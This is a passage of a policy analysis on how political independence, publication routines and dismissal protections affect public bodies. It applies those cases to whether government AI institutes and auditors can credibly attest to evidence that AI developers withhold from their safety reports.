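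Hanretty and Koop (2012), in *Shall the law set them free?*, studied 87 regulatory agencies in 17 Western European countries, in fields such as energy, financial markets and food safety. Political interference is hard to observe directly, so they examined the tenures of 321 chief executives. They combined how often an agency got a new chief within six months of a change of government with its turnover rate, which is one divided by the chiefs' average tenure in years. An agency whose chiefs last five years on average has a turnover rate of 0.2, close to the average in the study. The highest rate was 0.73. The US centre's two directors of 2026 lasted four days and about three months, which gives a turnover rate of more than seven, though two tenures are a tiny sample.

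Hanretty and Koop then scored each agency's formal independence from legal provisions such as the length of the chief's term and the permitted grounds for dismissal. Agencies with more legal protection had more actual independence on this measure, but the effect was modest. An increase of one standard deviation in formal independence raised actual independence by around 0.2, about a quarter of its standard deviation. An increase of one standard deviation in the rule of law, roughly the difference between Spain and the United Kingdom, raised it by about 0.5. Agencies were also more independent where more parties or institutions had to agree before the government could act, which makes it harder for a minister to punish a regulator.

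The result is fragile. Formal and actual independence were almost uncorrelated (0.03, where 1 would be a perfect match) before Hanretty and Koop adjusted for differences such as the rule of law. The evidence for an effect also weakened when they counted departures within nine or twelve months of a change of government instead of six. Low turnover could also mean either that ministers leave a chief alone or that the chief never gives them a reason to interfere. Hanretty and Koop found no signs of subservience in the biographies of long-serving chiefs, but reading the chiefs' decisions would be a stricter test.

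Clear-cut dismissals were rare. Agency chiefs more often resigned for political reasons, and most often the government declined to reappoint them. Britain's Labour government, for example, declined to reappoint the head of the Office of Fair Trading. According to a newspaper report that Hanretty and Koop quote, some people thought the real reason was that he had refused politically inspired demands for inquiries. A renewable term therefore gives its holder a reason to please ministers as it runs out. Even the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) has this weakness, because its leaders can serve a second term. A single, longer term would remove this weakness.

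Legal protection also seems to make politicians more likely to appoint people with party ties. In *The Politicization of Regulatory Agencies*, Ennser-Jedenastik (2016) examined about 700 senior appointments to more than 100 agencies in 16 Western European countries between 1996 and 2013. He recorded whether each person had ties to a governing party, for example as a former candidate, an adviser or a member. In the fifth of appointments with the least legal protection, 14% had such ties, compared with 35% in the fifth with the most. After he controlled for country, agency size and other factors, the estimated probability of such ties rose from 3% at the lowest level of protection to 26% at the highest. The odds were nearly three times as high for chief executives as for other senior posts.

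His explanation is that politicians who give up the power to instruct an agency try to make up for it by appointing an ally. Another possible explanation is that they want to reward supporters with posts that attract little attention. A party member can also be a scrupulous regulator, and the study did not examine the appointees' decisions. The pattern does not hold everywhere, since among ten Czech agencies between 1993 and 2021, stronger legal protection was associated with fewer party ties.

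Formal independence does seem to protect agency heads once they are in the job. For *Credibility Versus Control*, Ennser-Jedenastik followed the careers of 300 chief executives in 100 agencies. In a seminar abstract, Ennser-Jedenastik reports that high formal independence protected chiefs with ties to opposition parties from early removal.

Together, these findings support the earlier concern that job security can also protect a government's allies. A secure term would do little for the independence of an AI institute's director if one minister alone made the appointment.

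Politicians can also attack the decision to give regulators independent powers. Rangoni (2022), in *National de-delegation in multi-level settings*, describes European governments that set up independent regulators, quarrelled with them and then publicly questioned whether the regulators should ever have had their powers.

### Dismissals in Washington

On January 24, 2025, four days after taking office, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general. These officials investigate waste and misconduct inside federal departments. They read confidential files and report to both Congress and the head of the department, so they do for government roughly what an attester would do for AI developers. The law required the president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons, and he gave neither. In September 2025 a federal judge ruled that he had broken the law, but she refused to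 reinstate the eight inspectors who had sued, partly because he could dismiss them again after giving the notice.

Congress could write the same rule for the head of an AI institute. A president who obeyed it would have to give a reason in public, which might have been awkward in the case of Collin Burns at the US centre. But the inspectors' case suggests that a president who ignores such a rule may face no consequence beyond a critical judgment eight months later.

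In June 2025 President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission whose term ran until 2029. The law allowed Hanson's removal only for specific failings, and the White House accused him of none of them. Three weeks earlier, Trump had ordered the commission to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months.

There is no public evidence that Hanson was fired over a particular safety decision. But his colleagues then had to make each decision knowing that the president wanted faster approvals and was willing to fire a commissioner without giving cause. An AI commission with the same design would also be vulnerable, because the president could replace members until he had a majority.

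The third case ended differently. On August 1, 2025, Trump fired Erika McEntarfer, the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, hours after the bureau published weak employment figures and cut its estimates for the previous two months by 258,000 jobs. He claimed without evidence that the figures were rigged. McEntarfer had a four-year term, but the law let the president end it early.

Five weeks later the bureau reported on schedule that employers had added only 22,000 jobs in August, and it revised its June figure from a small gain to a loss. The president could remove the person in charge, but career staff compile these numbers by published methods, and the bureau announces its release dates well in advance. Economists would have noticed at once if officials had delayed the report or changed the method.

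Later reports could be less honest, because a loyal successor could gradually change how the bureau collects its data. Still, the case shows that routine can protect a finding when the law does not protect the director. The US AI centre has no such routine, so it missed no scheduled date when officials reportedly halted its assessments in June 2026.

### The February 2025 order

A president can also control an agency without dismissing anyone. On February 18, 2025, Trump signed an executive order extending White House supervision to agencies that Congress had designed to be independent. They now have to submit important draft regulations to the White House budget office, which had long reviewed those of ordinary departments. The budget office can also set performance standards for the agencies' heads and adjust the agencies' spending to fit the president's priorities. The agencies have to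 follow the president's and the attorney general's interpretations of the law. The order exempts the Federal Reserve's decisions on interest rates but not its supervision of banks.

An opinion piece published by AEI, a conservative think tank, argues that the order formalises what was already happening and may improve regulation, because independent agencies have often been slow to do rigorous economic analysis. This is a reasonable argument for reviewing a rule that will cost an industry billions, but a much weaker one for reviewing a finding of fact. If an AI regulator concluded that a developer's withheld evidence did not support its safety claim, a cost-benefit review could not make that conclusion more accurate.

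The order might not require the White House to approve an attestation, because an attestation is not a regulation. But the White House could influence which cases the regulator could afford to examine, and the attorney general could decide how much of its findings the law allowed the regulator to publish.

### *Trump v. Slaughter*

The Supreme Court settled much of the argument about dismissals on June 29, 2026. Trump had fired Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), in March 2025. The FTC enforces competition and consumer protection law, and its members had the same protection from dismissal as Hanson. Trump told Slaughter that keeping her would be inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and did not accuse her of misconduct. According to the ABA Journal, her dismissal was part of a wider campaign to replace perceived liberals at independent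 agencies with loyalists.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent Congress had relied on when it created many independent agencies. Six of the nine justices sided with the president. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the Constitution gives executive power to one person, who must be free to dismiss those who exercise it for him. Voters then know whom to blame when officials use that power badly. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that the ruling gave the president "a power unknown even to the English Crown", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Supreme Court Gives Trump 'King-Like' Power to Purge Independent Agencies* (2026).

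According to Ballotpedia, the Court had already struck down similar protections for the single directors of two financial agencies in 2020 and 2021. *Slaughter* did the same for a commission with several members, the last common design for an independent American regulator. The Court did not rule on the NRC, but it is hard to see why the same reasoning would not apply to a body that licenses reactors and fines their operators. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that Trump has also fired Democratic members of agencies that protect people from discrimination at work and from unsafe products.

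The FTC can make rules, punish violators and take them to court, and the U.S. Supreme Court called each of these powers executive. If Congress created an AI regulator with the same powers over developers, the president could therefore almost certainly dismiss its leaders at will.

An attester needs none of those powers. The Court declined to define the limits of executive power, but it contrasted the power to bring lawsuits with powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which can count as helping Congress make laws. A body that only read withheld information and reported on it might fit that description, especially if Congress placed it in the legislative branch beside the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress. The ruling may therefore have left more room for an independent attester than for an independent regulator.

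That room is uncertain. Justice Clarence Thomas did not join this part of the opinion, so it has only five votes. The Court also described the FTC's investigations of businesses together with its power to judge and penalise them, and did not say whether the president must be able to dismiss the head of a body that has only compulsory powers to investigate. Congress might have to choose between an attester that can fine a developer for hiding documents and one whose head the president cannot dismiss. Moving the attester to Congress would expose it to a different set of politicians. The Court likewise described independent agencies in general as insulated from the president but "not from politics".

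The ruling is about dismissal and does not stop Congress from requiring an institute to publish its findings by a fixed date. In earlier cases the Court removed only the unlawful protection against dismissal and left the rest of the statute in force, so a duty to publish could survive even if the director lost that protection. But a director without it might still avoid writing the report.

In a narrow ruling on the same day, the Court kept a member of the Federal Reserve's board in her seat because the administration had not let her argue her case before Trump fired her, according to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*. The Court treats the Federal Reserve as a possible exception because it resembles the early national banks, and an AI institute could not claim the same resemblance.

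### The inspectors in Iraq

Early in 2003, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) made something very close to an attestation, and it contradicted the US government. The United States and Britain had claimed that Iraq tried to buy uranium in Africa for nuclear weapons, but the public could not see the evidence. In February, American officials gave the IAEA copies of documents that appeared to record a sale by Niger.

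On March 7 the agency's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the UN Security Council that the documents were not authentic. One letter, for example, bore the signature of a minister who had left office more than a decade before the date on it. ElBaradei also reported that three months of inspections had found no sign that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later. American-led investigators eventually concluded that Iraq had ended the programme in 1991.

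ElBaradei could say this partly because no single government could dismiss him. The United States later opposed his reappointment but found too little support among the other countries on the agency's board, and he began a third term in 2005. His staff had also visited the sites, so they did not depend on the American account of what was there. The claim about Niger was also specific enough for a forged signature to discredit it.

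ElBaradei's report did not prevent the Iraq war. People in power may still ignore an attester that is independent and correct. His protection from political pressure is also hard to copy within one country, because he answered to 35 governments that disagreed about Iraq, while the heads of the American and British AI institutes each answer to one government.

### The Budget forecasts

In a dispute with the Treasury in late 2025, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) contradicted the government that funds it. On November 4, three weeks before the Budget, the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, gave a speech preparing voters for tax rises. She stressed that the OBR was about to lower its productivity forecast, which would reduce projected tax revenue.

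Two days after the Budget, the OBR's chair, Richard Hughes, published a letter to the House of Commons Treasury Committee listing the results of each confidential forecast round. By October 31, before the speech, the OBR had told the Treasury that higher tax receipts from other sources had offset much of the damage. Even without new measures, Reeves was on course to meet her main borrowing rule with £4.2 billion to spare.

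Opposition politicians accused the Chancellor of misleading the country. She replied that £4.2 billion, less than half the margin she had left herself in the spring, was too thin. David Miles, another of the OBR's leaders, told MPs that he saw no inconsistency between her description and the forecasts. The letter gave the public the withheld figures, so people could judge whether her account had been complete, but it did not show that she had lied.

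Hughes resigned on December 1, three days after he published the letter. He took responsibility for a separate failure, the OBR's Budget report becoming accessible online before Reeves gave her speech. No public evidence shows that ministers forced him out over the letter. But because he left so soon, his case doesn't show that a chair who embarrasses a Chancellor keeps the job. There is better evidence that the OBR itself stayed independent, because it went on publishing its forecasts under the same law.

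### The Boeing 737 MAX

These cases all concern pressure from politicians, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, failed in another way. In 2017 it certified Boeing's 737 MAX without properly understanding new flight control software, even though its head had a five-year term and the agency could demand Boeing's documents and refuse to let an aircraft fly.

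The software, called MCAS, could push the aircraft's nose down in response to a single sensor. Boeing made it much more powerful during development, but important FAA officials did not learn of the change. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees, under a long-standing system that Congress had encouraged because the agency lacked the staff to check everything itself. In a settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software, and that pilots' manuals left it out as a result. The software contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people.

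The FAA resembled the honest but poorly informed attester in the earlier worked example more than the one that leaned towards the developer, although congressional investigators also found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own engineers in Boeing's favour. The FAA's right to see documents did not help officials who did not know which ones to ask for. The European AI Office could have the same problem, since it too has strong legal powers but few staff.

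Foreign regulators also came to trust the FAA's judgment less. After the second crash, China and the European Union grounded the aircraft while the FAA still said it had no reason to. When the FAA cleared a redesigned version in November 2020, the European regulator completed its own review before allowing the aircraft back into service two months later.

### Which protections held

Rules that depended on the president's restraint protected independence least. The notice requirement for inspectors general and the limits on dismissing commissioners failed when Trump ignored them, and the courts either provided no useful remedy or agreed with him. This fits Hanretty and Koop's finding that the rule of law matters more to an agency's independence than the text of its statute. But their results from Western Europe are a poor guide to the United States after *Slaughter*, because an American president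 can now lawfully ignore many of the provisions they measured.

Protections that spread power among several governments or institutions did better. Mohamed ElBaradei kept his job as head of the International Atomic Energy Agency because dismissing him would have required other countries' votes. Publication routines also held up at the Bureau of Labor Statistics and the Office for Budget Responsibility. Neither protection helped with the 737 MAX, where the regulator needed more engineers of its own and more honesty from Boeing.

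These few cases cannot show how often a protected body resists its government. The American dismissals all involve one president, so they are closer to one test than several. The cases of defiance are well known because someone spoke out. If an inspector general softened a report to keep the job, or an agency dropped an inquiry after a telephone call, the public would probably never learn of it, so a list of known confrontations will make independent bodies look more resistant to pressure than they are. The European studies avoid this problem by counting every chief they could trace, but they measure the chiefs' careers, not the honesty of reports.

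The cases are mainly useful as evidence of what can go wrong. A single dismissal in June 2025 showed that a five-year term at the NRC did not stop the president from removing a commissioner, and a single aircraft certification showed that a regulator with full legal powers can vouch for something it has not understood. The Bureau of Labor Statistics and the IAEA show that a body can publish an unwelcome finding under heavy pressure, but each relied on published methods or its own inspectors. The American and British institutes mostly have neither when they read a developer's confidential files.

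## How could an institute under political direction make its word credible?

The surest remedy would be a statute like the one that protects the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), but neither Britain nor the United States has passed one for its AI institute. Without such a statute, a minister can overrule almost any promise the institute makes, though the institute can still arrange its work so that outsiders are likely to notice when one does.

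### Making interference easier to see

Ministers have the most opportunity to interfere if they can read a finding before deciding whether to publish it. They could instead agree the terms with the institute before anyone opens the developer's files. The terms would state the exact claim under review, the possible verdicts, the publication date and the grounds for removing text. A developer could ask the institute to cut a trade secret or a hazardous detail, but not to change the verdict. A minister could read the statement a day early, as the Chancellor does with the OBR's forecasts, but would have no right to alter it.

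In the United States, NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave it access to new models but did not provide for public transparency about the testing, according to the Congressional Research Service. Adding a publication date to such a contract would help only when the results were good, which is when publication matters least, because a company with bad results would not object if the institute missed the date. Somebody else, such as an auditor who works for the legislature, has to hold a copy of the terms and complain if they are not met.

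A strict rule might also discourage developers with weak evidence from volunteering for a review. The institute could counter this by publishing the names of companies that refuse. However, a company can have an innocent reason to refuse, such as the White House's request to keep new models from the British institute.

The institute could keep a public list of the reviews it has begun, so that readers could draw conclusions when it publishes no result. Each entry would give the developer, the model version, the claim and the due date. For an unreleased model, the institute could publish a numbered entry and add the names on the day of release.

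Such a list would still work if some reviews stalled for ordinary reasons. Suppose the neutral attester from the earlier example announces a thousand reviews. One in ten reviews stalls regardless of the evidence, and a minister suppresses 70% of the adverse findings from the other reviews. The public hears nothing about 239 cases, of which 133 are unsound, so silence raises the chance that a case is unsound from 20% to 56%. In the earlier example, without announcements, it rose to only 28%. If the institute also had to give a checkable reason for every stalled review, an unexplained silence would be as damaging as an adverse finding.

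Neither rule helps if the institute saw too little. It should therefore list what it read, what it asked for and did not get, and who chose the documents. It should also say whether it checked the original records or only the developer's summary. An AI institute could adopt two or three fixed phrases to describe what it saw, as nuclear inspectors do when they refer to "declared" material or "all" material, and journalists would soon learn to look for them.

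A senior official can soften a sentence without leaving a trace in the published version. Doing so is harder if the scientists who read the material sign the statement by name and have a right to publish a dissent. They have reputations outside government, and signing a false statement could still hurt them after they change jobs. The institute would also report how many scientists read the material, so that readers could tell if a signature was missing.

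Signing is risky for the scientists, because a minister who dislikes a dissent then knows whom to blame. Outside experts with secure university posts would risk less than civil servants. But if the minister picks agreeable experts, their signatures will add little credibility.

The institute could also send its full review to the legislature and the minister at the same time, so that someone outside the chain of command could compare the public statement with the evidence. Legislators have political interests too, and a committee controlled by the president's opponents would be more eager to reveal a suppressed warning than a suppressed reassurance. A professional auditor who answers to the whole legislature is therefore a better first reader. Developers will worry about leaks, but the auditor could read the most sensitive files at the developers' premises.

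Even with these rules, readers may not know which way an institute leans. A second attester under another government helps. In the worked example, an endorsement from an attester that leaned towards the developer raised the reader's confidence from 80% to 87%. A second endorsement raises it to only 92% if the second attester has the same lean, but to 98% if that attester is neutral.

Those figures hold only if the two attesters make their mistakes independently, which they will not if the developer gives both the same incomplete file. The attesters should reach their verdicts separately and publish them on the same day, because a joint statement can hide a disagreement. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar institutes in ten countries besides Britain, including France and Japan, so there are plenty of candidates. However, Washington has already shown it can interrupt a foreign institute's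 access to American models.

### A sample attestation

The table shows how a British institute might attest to the redacted footnote in Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. The review, dates and findings are invented, except for the doubt about the comparison in the fourth line, which METR actually raised.

| Line of the attestation | Doubt it addresses |
|---|---|
| "We announced this review on March 2 as number 14 and promised to publish the result by April 13." | The institute may have published only because the result was good. |
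| "Anthropic claims that Opus 4.6 differs too little from Opus 4.5 for a dramatic change in capability or style of reasoning. We checked whether the withheld text supports this." | The institute may seem to vouch for something broader, such as the model's safety. |
| "We read the whole passage and compared it with training records that we chose from Anthropic's index. We could not confirm that the index was complete." | Readers may not know how much the institute took on trust. |
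| "The passage is accurate but only partly supports the claim. The changes are large enough that Opus 4.5's good behaviour gives no strong assurance about Opus 4.6." | Accurate text may still fail to support the claim. |
| "The passage contains trade secrets, as its label states. We found nothing else in it that would change a careful reader's view of the risk." | The label may cover something embarrassing. |
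| "Anthropic asked us to cut two details of its training methods from this statement, and we agreed. The minister read it one day before publication and requested no changes." | Someone may have altered the wording. |
| "Four scientists read the material. Three have signed this statement, and the fourth explains below why she thinks the claim has no support." | Managers may have imposed a consensus. |
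| "Parliament's auditors have our full review. The European AI Office has read the same passage and publishes its own finding today." | Nobody outside the ministry may be able to catch a false statement. |

A politically directed institute would find the line about the minister the hardest to write. If the minister had demanded changes, the institute would have to admit it, lie or leave the line out. Readers who had seen the line in earlier attestations would notice if it were missing, and a lie would expose the signatories if the auditors found the original draft.

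Anthropic might object to the fourth line because it reveals that the training changes were fairly large. The institute would therefore need Anthropic to agree in advance that the verdict is not confidential. Otherwise the company could block bad findings as trade secrets and approve good ones.

The eight lines do not rule out that Anthropic left an important record out of its index, or that a minister steered the institute away from a more worrying passage. A legal right to documents would reduce the danger of an incomplete index. The institute could limit steering by choosing passages at random from all of a report's redactions, as the researchers in Gujarat did with their repeat measurements.

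### Proposals in Washington and London

Most American proposals aim to make the US centre permanent or better at testing, and do much less for its independence. The June 16 text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), which would write the centre into law, would let the director decide whether to publish an evaluation, "as the Director determines appropriate". This is a small improvement on an arrangement in which White House officials reportedly decide, because it gives the choice to a named person. But the Commerce Secretary would appoint the director, and the text sets no fixed term and no limit on dismissal.

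The bill would also forbid the centre to publish information from a developer without the developer's consent. An institute could probably still report that a redacted passage supported a claim, but a company might argue that an adverse verdict disclosed its information.

The bill lets the centre's director send assessments directly to the National Security Council and the White House science office, but gives the director no similar right to report to Congress. Congress would instead get a yearly report from the Secretary on matters such as the centre's budget, its priorities and foreign competition. The centre would also expire after five years unless Congress renewed it. More usefully, the bill requires evaluations of American models as well as adversaries', and lets the centre share information with similar institutes in friendly countries, which could help a second attester.

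The bill's stated purpose is to keep the United States ahead in AI research, development and evaluation, which helps to explain these gaps. Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell gave a similar reason for their own bill to authorise the centre. According to *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (Office of Senator Todd Young, 2026), their bill would promote voluntary standards and speed up innovation to support growth and national security.

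A more ambitious bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in July, would require large developers to publish safety frameworks and justify their redactions. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could set the standards for those justifications, which could make it harder for companies to withhold information under a vague label. But the Commerce Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary, so a politician would still control the official who judged the justifications.

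Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, supports giving the Commerce Department such powers. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), he argues that the federal government needs to build expertise before an emergency because it can't do so in a few months. He was writing about an earlier draft that would have moved the centre out of NIST, given it $100 million a year and let it write binding rules. He concedes that the plan depends on the Commerce Department doing a decent job, and that Lutnick has generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns.

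According to Lau and colleagues, the bill's Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, is reworking it and may go ahead without her Republican partner, Jay Obernolte. The new version would override only weaker state laws and would require audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Another bipartisan group released an outline of a SAFE AI Act in November. Its Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy, wants "an outside set of eyes" to check companies' work (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

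The Federation of American Scientists wants to fix the government's testing process without waiting for a new regulator. In its October paper, it proposed that outside research centres check the standard set by the National Security Agency (NSA), arguing that the public should not have to accept the results on "institutional faith". It admits that this would take extra time and money, but considers both manageable. It also asks NIST to publish criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" that get early access to models. This would make favouritism easier to spot, but the criteria would not tell the public what a review had found.

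The Center for Democracy and Technology has called on the White House to release the framework it uses to review models. Tim Harper, who works there, told CBS News that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law. Outsiders could then judge whether the test was demanding, and later whether officials had changed it to suit a particular company. The section on what developers must hand over would be the most valuable part for attestation.

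In Britain, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called in September 2026 for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator, citing severe risks to human rights. Such a regulator could examine withheld evidence about discrimination, a subject ministers have placed outside the AI Security Institute's work. It could also have a legal right to demand documents, which the institute lacks. But if the regulator also decided whether companies could release their models, it would have a reason to defend its past approvals. Parliament could avoid this by letting the regulator demand the documents and having a separate institute attest to them.

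### Private auditors and embedded evaluators

Private auditors are more independent of politicians than a government institute is, but often less independent of the companies they review. Illinois will require developers to undergo outside audits from 2028. Bullock thinks the audit provisions are well designed, but he expects auditors to compete to inconvenience their customers least, because the developer pays the auditor and the state has no explicit power to write detailed rules. The Gujarat experiment supports his concern.

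California also passed laws on AI auditors in 2026. Bullock's broader doubt would apply there too, since he thinks no state agency can match the federal government's capacity to run such a programme. But a state government does not answer to the president, so a state audit could continue while the White House kept the US centre quiet.

The FRONTIER Act would create a national system of licensed private verifiers. Its sponsors favour private organisations because they are "inherently more agile than a federal regulator", according to the *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, adds that nobody yet knows how much testing is enough to call a system safe, so the science has to develop quickly.

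The bill gives verifiers some reason to be honest, because a verifier could lose its licence if a model it had approved proved inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. This resembles the accuracy pay in Gujarat, although a verifier might wait years to learn whether its judgement was right. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, would report every year on whether the audit industry was still independent of AI companies, according to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*.

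The bill's independence rules concern ties to the AI industry and do little about pressure from the Commerce Department, which would grant and revoke the licences. An official could threaten to revoke the licence of a verifier that embarrassed a favoured company. Expert panels would advise on licensing under the bill, which would make a crude threat more awkward, but the Under Secretary would decide.

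Anthropic has proposed its own version, which would make evaluators register with the Commerce Department and report imminent severe risks within 72 hours, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Developers could pay evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the outcome, but an evaluator that wants another contract would still have a reason to please its client. Because companies now choose their own evaluators, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a stronger remedy, an independent body that would accredit and fund evaluators. This is close to the central pool that paid auditors in Gujarat.

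The voluntary White House Accord of September 2026 also calls for external auditors to check whether a company's controls work and to report to an independent committee of its board, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The accord sets no common testing method and gives the government no role in appointing the auditor. The committee may well use the reports to fix problems, but they would not be attestations because the public would not see them. The administration has not said how it will monitor compliance, according to the Associated Press.

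Embedded evaluators could learn more than an auditor who visits once a year, because they work beside the developer's staff and are more likely to hear about an experiment missing from the safety report. This matters because the withheld information that most affected METR's conclusions in its reviews was not in any marked redaction. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

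But no law requires either company to keep its promise. A developer could limit the evaluators' access or send them home when they found something serious. Evaluators could reveal this by publishing a monthly statement of the access they still have. If the statement stopped or became shorter, the public would know to ask why. Evaluators may also grow friendly with the people they work beside, so their employer should rotate them and let them publish without the developer's approval.

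### What closeness to government can offer

An institute with cleared staff may be the only body that can attest to passages that national security law bars private evaluators from seeing. Representative Josh Gottheimer, who wants mandatory government reviews, argues that outside testers lack the clearances and capacity to replace those reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

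The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that there are only about five frontier developers. A government team could review all of them sooner than a new industry of private assessors could establish itself, and perhaps more independently, since it would not need the developers' fees.

Governments also have leverage. Gottheimer's American AI Security Act, which he introduced in November with the Republican Mike Lawler, would make developers give the NSA access to their models before release, along with information about training and safety tests, the kind of material behind Anthropic's footnote. Release would generally depend on following the NSA's recommendations. However, a developer could release its model if the government missed its deadline, so a president could weaken the review by understaffing it.

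This kind of leverage gets the government evidence but doesn't make the resulting statement more believable. An intelligence agency may prefer to tell the developer about a problem and say nothing in public. A civilian institute could publish the verdict while the agency kept the evidence, if the institute's own cleared scientists had read that evidence. If the institute had only the agency's word, it should disclose this in the statement.

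The democratic argument is that voters can remove a government that misleads them, but can't remove METR or a firm of auditors. This is a real advantage, but only if voters eventually find out they were misled. Trade secrets about training often lose their value as developers adopt newer methods, so an institute could promise to release the passages it had reviewed after a fixed number of years, except any that were still hazardous or classified. Readers could then compare its old verdicts with the text. A minister might still risk a scandal that would fall on a successor, but the scientists who signed the statement would expect to face it themselves.
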